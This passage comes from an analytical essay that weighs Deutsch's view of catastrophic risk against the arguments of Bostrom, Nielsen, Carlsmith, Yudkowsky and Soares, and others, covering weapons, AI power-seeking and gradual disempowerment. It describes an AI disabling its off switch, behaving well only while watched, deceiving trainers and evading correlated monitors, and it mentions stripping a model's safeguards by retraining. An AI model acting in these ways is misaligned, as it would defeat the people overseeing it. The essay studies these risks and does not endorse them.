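Only the first type fits Deutsch's sentence well. A government that launches a first strike because it fears one from its rival may have ordinary motives, and in the last two types nobody intends a catastrophe. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's hypothesis therefore has reason to doubt the strong version of Deutsch's claim, even though Bostrom shares Deutsch's concern about weapons.

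Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how hard it is to use and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, because devastating civilization would take hundreds of successful attacks. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few more years.

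In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls dangers of this kind "recipes for ruin". He later defined a recipe for ruin as a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today. He places the vulnerable world at one end of a continuum and, at the other, a "friendly" world in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

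Nielsen argues that a recipe for ruin could be possible even though nature has not stumbled on one during the Earth's long history, because chance explores only a minute fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, whereas someone who understands matter knows where to look. He also came to think that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the defenses that exist as well as on the laws of physics. A germ that would wipe out one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if someone had built a good shield first. But he allows that there may be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented.

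A small group may know how to build a weapon but lack the materials. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only around $50,000 if bought as electricity at about five cents a kilowatt hour. But fissile material is hard for a small group to get, which is why eighty years of progress in physics have not given terrorists atomic bombs. Living things, however, reproduce by themselves, which helps explain why many people who worry about small groups worry most about biology.

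The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to something like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen suspects that such disagreements depend a good deal on training, because physicists and chemists have often seen how much power can lie hidden in matter and economists have not. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because Nielsen and Deutsch disagree even though both are physicists known for their work on quantum computing. Nielsen also admits that no one can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop.

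### The arithmetic of many possible attackers

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimated how long a civilization can last once it has advanced biotechnology. Suppose E people are able to end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. Civilization survives the year only if none of them does, which has a probability of (1 − P)^E, and it survives y years with a probability of (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years, so doubling the number of capable people shortens it as much as doubling each person's probability of ending civilization.

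Sotos used the number of authors listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the necessary skills. His median survival time for civilization was decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human behaviour. The estimate of skilled people is weak because publishing a biology paper doesn't show that someone could make a weapon that ends civilization. Nobody is known to be able to make one now. The model is more useful for showing what would follow if many people could make such a weapon.

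Deutsch's guess in the dialogue hosted by Walker, that at most one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society, provides numbers for an example, since it implies about 80 such people in the world. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of acquiring and using a weapon that would end civilization. The risk is then 1 − 0.9999^80, or about 0.8 per cent a year, which sounds tolerable. Over a century it adds up to about 55 per cent. The risk rises steeply as the weapon becomes easier to get:

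| Each person's chance per year | Risk in one year | Risk over a century | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 55% | 87 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 9 years |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | almost 100% | 10 months |

These figures depend on doubtful assumptions. Deutsch's estimate was an offhand remark, and it referred to people who are a serious danger to society, most of whom presumably don't want to end it. Bostrom, however, finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon and that no threat would deter them. That would be over 8,000 people, a hundred times Deutsch's number. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the risk of at least one such attack would be about 55 per cent a year, though it would destroy a city and not necessarily civilization.

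The calculation also assumes that the 80 people act independently. If all of them belonged to one cult and succeeded or failed together, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 0.8 per cent. But dependence can also raise the risk, because a method that one person publishes becomes available to all the others at once.

The most important assumption is that the risk stays constant. If it started at 0.8 per cent a year and halved every 20 years, the total risk over all future time would be about 21 per cent. If it doubled every 20 years instead, civilization would have an even chance of ending within about 40 years. So the estimate for a single year matters less than whether protection improves faster than access.

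Suppose that police, export controls and laboratory checks stop 90 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. If access becomes ten times easier, there will be ten times as many such attempts, and these measures will have to stop 99 in 100 to keep the risk the same. After another tenfold change, they will have to stop 999 in 1,000. The current risk may already be too high. To bring the risk over a century down to 1 per cent in the example, each person's yearly chance would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 800,000.

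Reducing the number of people who want to attack would also help, though perhaps not by much. Halving their number doubles the median survival time in Sotos's model, but Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. He argues that nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization with a future weapon. If one is enough, cutting the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would make little difference.

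### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch would object to the whole calculation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers Rees by name and argues that the future of civilization is unlike Russian roulette, where the player knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. He told Pinker that asking people for their probability of doom is a trap, because anyone who says one in a million loses the argument when the other side replies that this is much too high a risk of human extinction.

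This is a reasonable objection to Rees's even odds, and to the 55 per cent above if one takes it as a forecast. But the formula can also be a conditional statement about what would happen if a certain number of people had a certain chance of success. Deutsch accepts conditional questions, and said in the same conversation that it is reasonable to discuss what would happen if somebody made a computer that could do a particular thing.

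His positive case starts from the book's claim that all evils result from a lack of knowledge, so people can in principle prevent any disaster that the laws of nature allow them to prevent. A society that encourages criticism finds and corrects its mistakes, while a closed society suppresses the people who would have pointed them out. Open societies should therefore create knowledge faster than their enemies and be able to stay ahead of them. On this view, slowing progress is itself dangerous because it delays the knowledge people will need for the next unforeseen problem, whether or not that problem involves a weapon.

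When Walker asked whether it could ever be right to halt the development of a technology, Deutsch said that under some circumstances there might be an argument for a moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities. But he said that not everybody will obey a moratorium, and that "the bad actors are definitely not going to obey it" if they expect a military advantage from breaking it. He distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

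Pinker asked whether anyone would have invented the atomic bomb without the war against the Nazis. Deutsch replied that imperial Japan could have done it too with enough resources, and that it had already made biological weapons and used them in China. He thought that countries such as North Korea would probably have nuclear weapons by now in any case, and would be much more dangerous if the West had none. Pinker then wondered whether the world might have had microchips and vaccines but no weapons of mass destruction. Deutsch thought this unlikely, because nobody has yet worked out how to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors. In his view, few civilization-ending weapons exist today because "Enlightenment countries" hold nuclear ones. He argued that attacking America with biological weapons would be pointless, even if America had none, because America would retaliate with nuclear weapons.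 He said that this gives the world "decades of leeway" to suppress bad actors at the level of states.

Deutsch also conceded to the pessimists that a country now needs a much smaller share of its wealth to make nuclear weapons than in 1944, and that this trend will continue. Pinker asked whether costs would have fallen this way if nobody had made the first investment. Deutsch answered that latecomers would have lost a fixed amount of time, at a declining cost. He also said that "we're doomed" unless people eventually solve the problem of spreading the Enlightenment. He and Rees therefore agree that destruction is getting cheaper, but differ about whether open societies can use the time they have.

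### Attackers nobody can deter

Deutsch's argument about deterrence is strongest when the enemy is a state, the kind he mentioned. A government has cities to lose, and everyone knows where they are. A cult that wants the world to end may welcome retaliation, and Aum Shinrikyo, which sought weapons of mass destruction in Japan, shows that such groups exist. Bostrom observes that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even if the authorities are certain to catch every attacker, because some people will attack anyway.

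Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. A missile's path shows where it came from, but an engineered disease could spread for weeks before anyone suspected a deliberate release, and even then investigators might not be able to trace it. A state that expected to stay anonymous would have less reason to fear America's nuclear weapons. So deterrence, which can't stop small groups from using biological weapons, could also become less effective against states that have them.

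Even if open societies learn faster than their enemies, their enemies can copy what they learn. Open societies publish their discoveries, partly because criticism depends on publication, and a method that took a thousand researchers ten years to find may take a competent reader a few weeks to follow. Faster learning would therefore also give their enemies more to copy. Secrecy could help in a few cases, but Bostrom considers it at best a stopgap, because other people can make the same discovery independently.

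A large lead in knowledge may also come too late. If the number of infections doubles every five days, one case becomes about a million in a hundred days. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any previous vaccine, but it still took them most of a year, and more than a million people had died by then. Deutsch's principle that problems are soluble given the right knowledge sets no limit on how long it takes to find and use that knowledge. His argument that people could always understand an AGI has a similar gap, because they might not understand it in time.

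A defender of Deutsch could point out that some defences can be prepared before an attack. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and routine testing of sewage would help against many diseases, including ones that nobody has yet designed. An open society could work on all of these now, which would reduce the attacker's head start. But this requires people to develop protective technologies before destructive ones, and faster progress in general doesn't guarantee that order. Bostrom recommends trying to bring it about by slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research on new ways of enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

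Restraint may also be worth more than Deutsch allows. Nielsen describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of normal molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards some basic elements of such life jointly published a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. A malicious group could ignore their example, but it would have to do the basic research itself, and small groups are generally bad at basic research. Deutsch's point about moratoria applies more strongly to a rich state that can run its own programme. Even there, restraint might delay the weapon, and if decades of leeway are valuable when deterrence provides them, they should also be valuable when restraint does.

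Bostrom doubts that any of these measures would be enough in the worst cases. He concludes that a general protection against Type 1 technologies would require extremely effective preventive policing. As an illustration, he imagines a system in which everyone has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officers review them. He does not say that such a system would be worthwhile, and he deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against it.

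Those arguments are serious, particularly from Deutsch's point of view. A government that can watch everybody can also silence its critics, which would destroy an open society's means of correcting its mistakes. It could become a permanent tyranny, which many writers count as an existential catastrophe in itself, and it might drive some otherwise peaceful people to violence. Nielsen is also wary of such surveillance, but he wonders whether people could design a form of it that detects preparations for mass murder while giving strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He has posed this as an open problem and has not offered a design.

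### An obedient AI in the wrong hands

Nielsen applies this argument to artificial superintelligence. Like Deutsch, he thinks people pay too much attention to machines that rebel. But he draws a much more alarming conclusion, because he expects superintelligence to accelerate science and hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin. Even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult, so he cares more about how much power a system confers than about who operates it.

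Pinker gave a reason to doubt that small groups will ever have such power. He told Deutsch that the more sophisticated a technology is, the more people it takes to create, and the more it falls under the ordinary constraints on companies and institutions. He thought a teenager in his basement was unlikely to defeat every technology company and government combined. But using a system takes far fewer people than creating it. Once a company has released an AI model, or a thief has copied it, one person may be able to run it, and if Nielsen is right about superintelligence, that person would have something like a team of brilliant scientific advisers. Pinker himself raised the possibility of a malevolent person using AI to engineer a "supervirus" and said that nobody knows whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers.

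Nielsen thinks that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, as developers already do to some extent, provides only unstable protection. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that hides dangerous truths from them, and some open-source developers will object to such restrictions on principle. People can also remove the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

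He also sees a deeper difference between making a machine more knowledgeable and choosing what it should keep secret. Developers can check a machine's understanding against reality, so they have a clear target. Deciding what it should refuse to reveal requires people to agree about values, and their opinions change.

Nielsen thinks his opponents' best objection is that, even if safeguards on individual AI systems fail, humanity could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use the police and intelligence agencies, with AI's help. People have usually dealt with new technologies this way, responding to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen agrees that this approach generally works, but he worries that superintelligence may create dangers faster than institutions can adapt. He recalls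 that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and President Truman's chief military adviser, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

How fast new dangers would appear depends on how much of science is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments. Deutsch and Pinker stress the need for experiments. Nielsen accepts that experiments will remain a bottleneck, but expects robots to collect data much faster than people can. Neither side can settle this in advance. Nielsen acknowledges that his own case is hard to make, because anyone who describes a detailed path to catastrophe shows that finding it did not take a superintelligence, and may also help someone follow it.

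His argument also creates a problem for Deutsch's reassurance that people will keep up with AGIs by adding memory and speed to their own brains. Nielsen replies that this might help against a rogue machine, but the enhanced people would also be better able to find and use catastrophic technologies. If everyone could think like a team of scientists, the 80 people in the example could do so too.

Nielsen's most controversial argument is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. He argues that much of this work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. One reason is that other developers can adapt the techniques used to build a safe system and build a less safe one more cheaply. Reliable obedience also makes a system more useful, which gives people more reason to buy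 it and investors more reason to fund the next one.

This doesn't show that alignment work is harmful overall. If companies would develop superintelligence at almost the same speed without it, abandoning it would gain the world little time and leave it with machines that are just as powerful but less predictable. Defenders also need AI systems that do what they ask, for example to find vaccines or screen orders for genetic material. Nielsen's argument is strongest against the belief that alignment alone would make superintelligence safe. A developer who solved the problem completely would still have to decide who may use the system and what it should refuse to do, and to stop anyone from stealing a copy.

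## The argument that loss of control is a separate danger

An AI could be dangerous because it obeys people who want to do harm, such as a doomsday cult. Many AI researchers also fear an AI that obeys nobody, which they think could do as much harm even if everyone who built and used it meant well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts this danger with an accident at a nuclear plant. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist removal. A capable AI with the wrong objective might do both. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the paper while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It remains one of the clearest statements of the case because it breaks the argument into steps that a critic can reject one at a time.

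### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2014. Carlsmith takes a list of these intermediate goals from them: staying in existence, stopping others from changing the agent's objectives, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to pursue these, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

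Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will. Its overall chance of success is 72 per cent. If it could disable its off switch, doing so would give it a better chance, even if this hindered its work enough to lower the 90 per cent to 85. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting blades of grass.

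The same reasoning can favour obedience. If operators had an even chance of discovering the attempt to disable the switch, and would then turn the system off at once, the system's chance of success would fall to about 42 per cent. A system that reasoned this way would leave the switch alone as long as people were likely to catch it, so they could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once they no longer could.

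Carlsmith points out that an AI could harm people without hating them, because harming them may be useful to it if they threaten its objective or compete with it for resources. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that the machine need not be conscious or hostile to cause a catastrophe. But they stress that the argument is conditional, and that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

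The calculation assumes that the system plans ahead, understands what the switch does, and gives completing the task more weight than having permission to continue. Designers could try to build a system that stops and asks for guidance when something unexpected happens. Carlsmith also accepts that an AI can pursue the wrong objective without seeking power. He imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. That might be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to take over more computers or stop engineers from correcting it.

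As early evidence, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to control blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them. This shows that agents can learn that resources are useful without being directly rewarded for acquiring them, but not that they would defy their makers, because nobody tried to discourage them from taking the blocks.

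Deutsch would object to one item on the list, protecting one's current goals, because a person in his sense revises even its deepest goals and so has little reason to protect the ones it has now. But someone who doesn't know what she will want in ten years still has good reasons to stay alive and save money. Most of the list therefore applies to Deutsch's persons too, and the argument does not depend entirely on the orthogonality thesis. Humans mostly pursue these things by working and trading, partly because they care about one another and partly because no individual is strong enough to take everything. AGIs might do the same, but the second reason would weaken if they became much stronger than everyone else.

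### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. In 2021 he gave each step of the argument a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier steps were true:

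| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
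| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15 per cent of its value, so that 40 per cent becomes 46, is enough to double the result to just over 10 per cent. Anyone who is certain of the first two premises gets almost 10 per cent without changing the others.

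Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also make a risk look smaller than it is. When people judge the later premises, they may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones are true, and a long list of premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound.

Deutsch rejects probabilities of this sort altogether, but his views suggest which premises he would deny. He would probably accept that APS systems are possible, since he expects AGI to arrive one day. If these systems were persons, he would reject the third premise, because he trusts upbringing to make them decent citizens and thinks attempts to fix their objectives would create the danger. If they weren't persons, he would more likely reject the fifth premise, because he thinks an uncreative machine would eventually meet a problem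 it couldn't solve.

The second answer is weaker. Carlsmith's definition requires a machine to beat the best humans at only some tasks that bring power, and hacking or persuasion might be enough. Its opponents could produce new scientific explanations, which such a machine might never do, but they would have to produce them in time to stop it.

Pinker has a different reason to doubt the third premise. In the dialogue hosted by Walker, he said that engineers don't add brakes to a car as a separate safety measure, because doing what the driver wants is part of what a car is for. Likewise, a bicycle tyre that bursts is a bad tyre. He thought AI should be the same, with every AI researcher also a safety researcher. Deutsch agreed with this for ordinary AI.

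This describes most engineering well, and it gives good reason to expect companies to correct faults they can see. But the third premise is about systems that look attractive to use despite their faults. An AI that understood its situation might behave better during an inspection than in normal use, which a tyre can't do. Carlsmith gives the example of a system penalised for lying during training, which may learn not to lie or may learn only to avoid lies its trainers would detect.

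Carlsmith expects early failures to serve as warnings, and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. He notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. Deutsch relies on this kind of correction, and it is one reason Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35 per cent chance of being false and the fifth a 60 per cent chance.

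He has several reasons not to rely on warnings alone. People can recognise a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem. Some companies or governments may go ahead despite warnings, which puts pressure on more cautious rivals. More capable systems may also be better at hiding their problems. This concealment is the most serious difficulty for Deutsch, because criticism can only correct errors that somebody has noticed.

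### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They argue that developers adjust an enormous number of values inside a modern AI until it performs well, rather than writing its objectives into it, so its drives may differ from the ones the developers wanted. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with such drives would put the resources people need to other uses, and people would lose the resulting conflict. They conclude that the world has to stop anyone from building one.

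Their title begins with "if", so their claim takes the first two of Carlsmith's premises as given. To reach even a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, they would need to give the other four an average probability of about 97 per cent. Carlsmith gave two of those four 40 per cent. But Yudkowsky regards dividing an argument into many uncertain stages as a fallacy that makes almost anything look unlikely. In his view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals makes the later steps nearly inevitable, so they are not really separate uncertainties.

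A review in Lawfare concludes that the book doesn't prove its main thesis because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The first two questions correspond closely to Carlsmith's third and fifth premises. The third question matters because weaker systems might give people warnings and better defences.

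The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes confuse imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. An imperfectly aligned AI doesn't always try to do what its developer or user intended, while a catastrophically misaligned one tries hard to take power from all of humanity whenever it has an opportunity. The unreliable grid controller is imperfectly aligned, and evidence that AI systems often behave imperfectly is not by itself evidence that they are catastrophically misaligned. This seems to me the most important criticism. To answer it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that small errors in an AI's objectives usually become large ones as it grows more capable.

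Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the more basic complaint that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, a superintelligence will defeat people by definition, whatever obstacles it meets. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also finds that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises and is less coherent than its authors' earlier work.

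The complaint about definitions mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's version. By intelligence he means only a loose group of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and he warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "capable of anything". In his account, a power-seeking AI might lack computers, money or the ability to hide, and it might face opponents with excellent AI systems of their own. Critics who show only that the book claims too much certainty therefore don't refute the general argument.

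### Losing influence without a conflict

People could also lose control of AI even if no machine seeks power. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, review writing that distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The engineering method they adopt also accounts for accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that even if researchers solved alignment completely, an ordinary malfunction in a powerful system with access to critical infrastructure could cause a disaster.

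*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of the passive route. It argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, without any single breakthrough or openly hostile machines. According to the paper, economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, taking their money elsewhere or refusing to cooperate.

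Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost every job. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that don't. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from highly automated companies, and they need fewer people to run offices or keep order. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what people believe and want. Each step may be legal, profitable and even popular. Eventually, institutions no longer depend on work or taxes that people could withhold, so they have little reason to serve them.

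*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this route as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In its version, people who have lost their jobs to AI can no longer afford what they need to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could also permanently lose power while remaining alive and even prosperous. They add that handing decisions to machines is not a catastrophe as long as people can realistically take them back.

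If gradual disempowerment is a real existential risk, it refutes the strong version of Deutsch's claim. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the best reason to doubt that it is one. He observes that Kulveit and colleagues, like Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a related account, include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in reality people interpret what is happening to them, form movements, fight over it and change direction.

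Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound beforehand. In the same way, people's expectations of AI could cause upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology has the effects they fear. This upheaval could lead to anything from strict limits on AI to violent conflict, so a smooth decline over several decades is only one of many possibilities.

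This is a strong objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is the natural course of events. It is weaker against the claim that it could happen, because people need some kind of power to resist. A general strike can stop an economy that runs on human work, but would hardly disturb one that doesn't. People would be best able to resist early on, when AI still brought obvious benefits and few losses, and might only want to resist after losing their best means of doing so. Timing therefore matters to Jedlička's argument. If many people start to object while employers and governments still need them, they have a good chance of changing the outcome.

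If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, the owners would keep their influence even if everyone else lost theirs. That would be an extreme concentration of power among humans, and the owners might deserve to be called enemies of civilization. For gradual disempowerment to be complete, the owners would have to lose control too, perhaps because any owner who overruled the machines would fall behind competitors who let the machines decide.

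Deutsch could also reply by pointing to his 2019 essay, where he calls the open society the only stable kind. This suggests that a world in which people had lost their influence would not last. But the same essay describes hundreds of thousands of years in which human cultures suppressed almost all innovation. Even if that condition was unstable, it lasted that long without anybody having to plan it.

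### How an AI adversary would differ from a human one

Even if an AI became an enemy, Deutsch could say that civilization already knows how to deal with enemies. Society could restrict the AI's resources, punish it or persuade it to change its mind. But an AI might be harder to deal with than an armed human in three respects.

**Controls on dangerous materials may not prevent loss of control.** Police and inspectors can keep a terrorist from getting plutonium. An AI might gain power by breaking into computers, earning money, persuading people or providing services they come to depend on, none of which requires a dangerous substance. Carlsmith even thinks an AI's main route to power could be peaceful. An AI that did try to make a weapon of mass destruction would face the same obstacles as a cult, and would also have to find a way to do the physical work.

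An AI needs hardware, which is why Deutsch thinks fines would work against a criminal AGI. He is right that this is a constraint. Carlsmith notes that a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, which makes it hard to build one in secret. But computers are everywhere and have countless legitimate uses, so keeping them from an AI is much harder than keeping plutonium from a terrorist, though the difference is one of degree. A fine also works only if the AI has property that a court can find, so it wouldn't affect computing power that the AI had stolen or rented under somebody else's name.

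**Punishment may not deter AI systems.** Carlsmith suggests that AI systems, unlike states, might have no "return address" to retaliate against. They might also keep backup copies and need quite different conditions from humans to survive, so a threat that would terrify a government might not affect them.

Instrumental convergence gives Deutsch some unexpected support. If almost any goal makes resources valuable, then almost any AI has a reason to avoid losing them and should respond to fines, even without a conscience. But it would respond only while the court was stronger than it was and likely to catch it. Fines may therefore be enough to control one AI among many, but not one powerful enough to ignore the court.

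Deutsch doesn't want to rely on punishment anyway. He writes that society couldn't work if people obeyed the law mainly out of fear, and that supposing they do denies that they are moral agents. He would rather persuade an AGI than threaten it. Argument could change what an AGI wants if it is a person in his sense, but if it is a capable system with a fixed goal, argument can only change its beliefs about how to reach that goal. People might still bargain with such a system. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems, but he doubts that these would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power. The second difference therefore holds for machines that aren't persons.

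**The systems used for defence may be the ones that fail.** A society under attack from terrorists can normally trust its own alarms, laboratories and police computers. If AI systems came to run all of these, the same fault in the AI could both cause an attack and disable the defence against it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when important institutions depend on the same models, failures may happen together.

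Shared faults can make a group of monitoring systems much less reliable. Suppose five systems each miss 10 per cent of attempts to evade them. All five will miss the same attempt only once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Carlsmith is right that future defenders will also have much better tools than people had in 2021, including narrow AI systems that have no reason to seek power. But these tools help only to the extent that they don't share the faults of the system they are guarding against.

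Human institutions can fail in this way too. Armies have overthrown the governments they were supposed to protect. But a faulty AI with many copies doesn't need the many willing accomplices that a coup does. Deutsch's remedies of fines, punishment and persuasion don't help here, because they depend on working institutions to apply them. His wider philosophy does suggest having many AGIs with different upbringings who criticise one another. That would be safer than a million copies of one AGI, but companies may not choose it, because copying is so much cheaper.

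### Whether self-improvement must wait for experiments

Many stories about loss of control include an AI that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far exceeds human intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* splits this idea into three claims: that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, that the growth will accelerate, and that it will lead to a discontinuity in human history. One could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

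Deutsch and Pinker reject the idea of a sudden runaway. Pinker told Deutsch that knowledge limits how fast anything can progress, and that nobody can deduce all of it from first principles. For instance, doctors have to run a trial and wait for patients to respond to find out whether a treatment works. Deutsch added that an AI would need to do science to improve its hardware, and that its experiments would take time no matter how fast it thought. He considered the runaway one of the least plausible parts of the scenario.

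A simple calculation supports them. Suppose thinking takes 70 per cent of the time on a project and waiting for experiments takes the other 30 per cent. Making the thinking a hundred times faster would make the whole project only about 3.3 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI argued over the same point. One feared an AI with millions of copies working day and night towards a shared goal. Another replied that even a million fast-thinking AIs designing a rocket would have to test their designs in the physical world.

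The limit is much less strict where experiments take little time. If waiting took up only 3 per cent of a project's time, thinking a hundred times faster would make the whole project about 25 times faster. Much AI research consists of writing programs and testing them on computers, which doesn't require patients or rockets. Deutsch's point about hardware doesn't cover improvements in software, but Carlsmith observes that an AI trying to improve itself may still need a lot of computing power, new data, and trial and error.

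Mathematical research depends even less on the physical world, and OpenAI's 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows that an AI can now do original work in the field. But that result did not make the model better at building AI. A self-sustaining loop requires each improvement to cause another that is at least as large. If every gain led to a further gain half its size, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. If every gain led to one 10 per cent larger, the tenth further gain would be about 2.6 times the first, and growth would keep accelerating until something else ran short.

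For this reason, the share of research that AI performs is a poor measure of how close such a loop is. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its progress much if the company spent most of its time waiting for computers or deciding what to try next. Finding out whether the loop sustains itself would require measuring how much each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

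Deutsch and Pinker therefore have a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to become all-powerful overnight. Slower progress also lowers the risk more generally, since it gives people more time to notice failures and correct them. But Carlsmith explicitly does not assume an explosive rise in AI capabilities or a single machine that takes over the world, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. Many AI systems of roughly equal ability could together take power from humanity after years of ordinary commercial progress, even if every experiment took as long as it needed.

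## What past attacks and models of catastrophe show

Much of the argument about uncontrolled AI concerns machines that nobody has built yet, but people have already made weapons of mass destruction, used them and nearly used them by mistake. We can therefore check how well Deutsch's phrase about weapons in the hands of the enemies of civilization fits what happened.

### An apocalyptic cult and a government scientist

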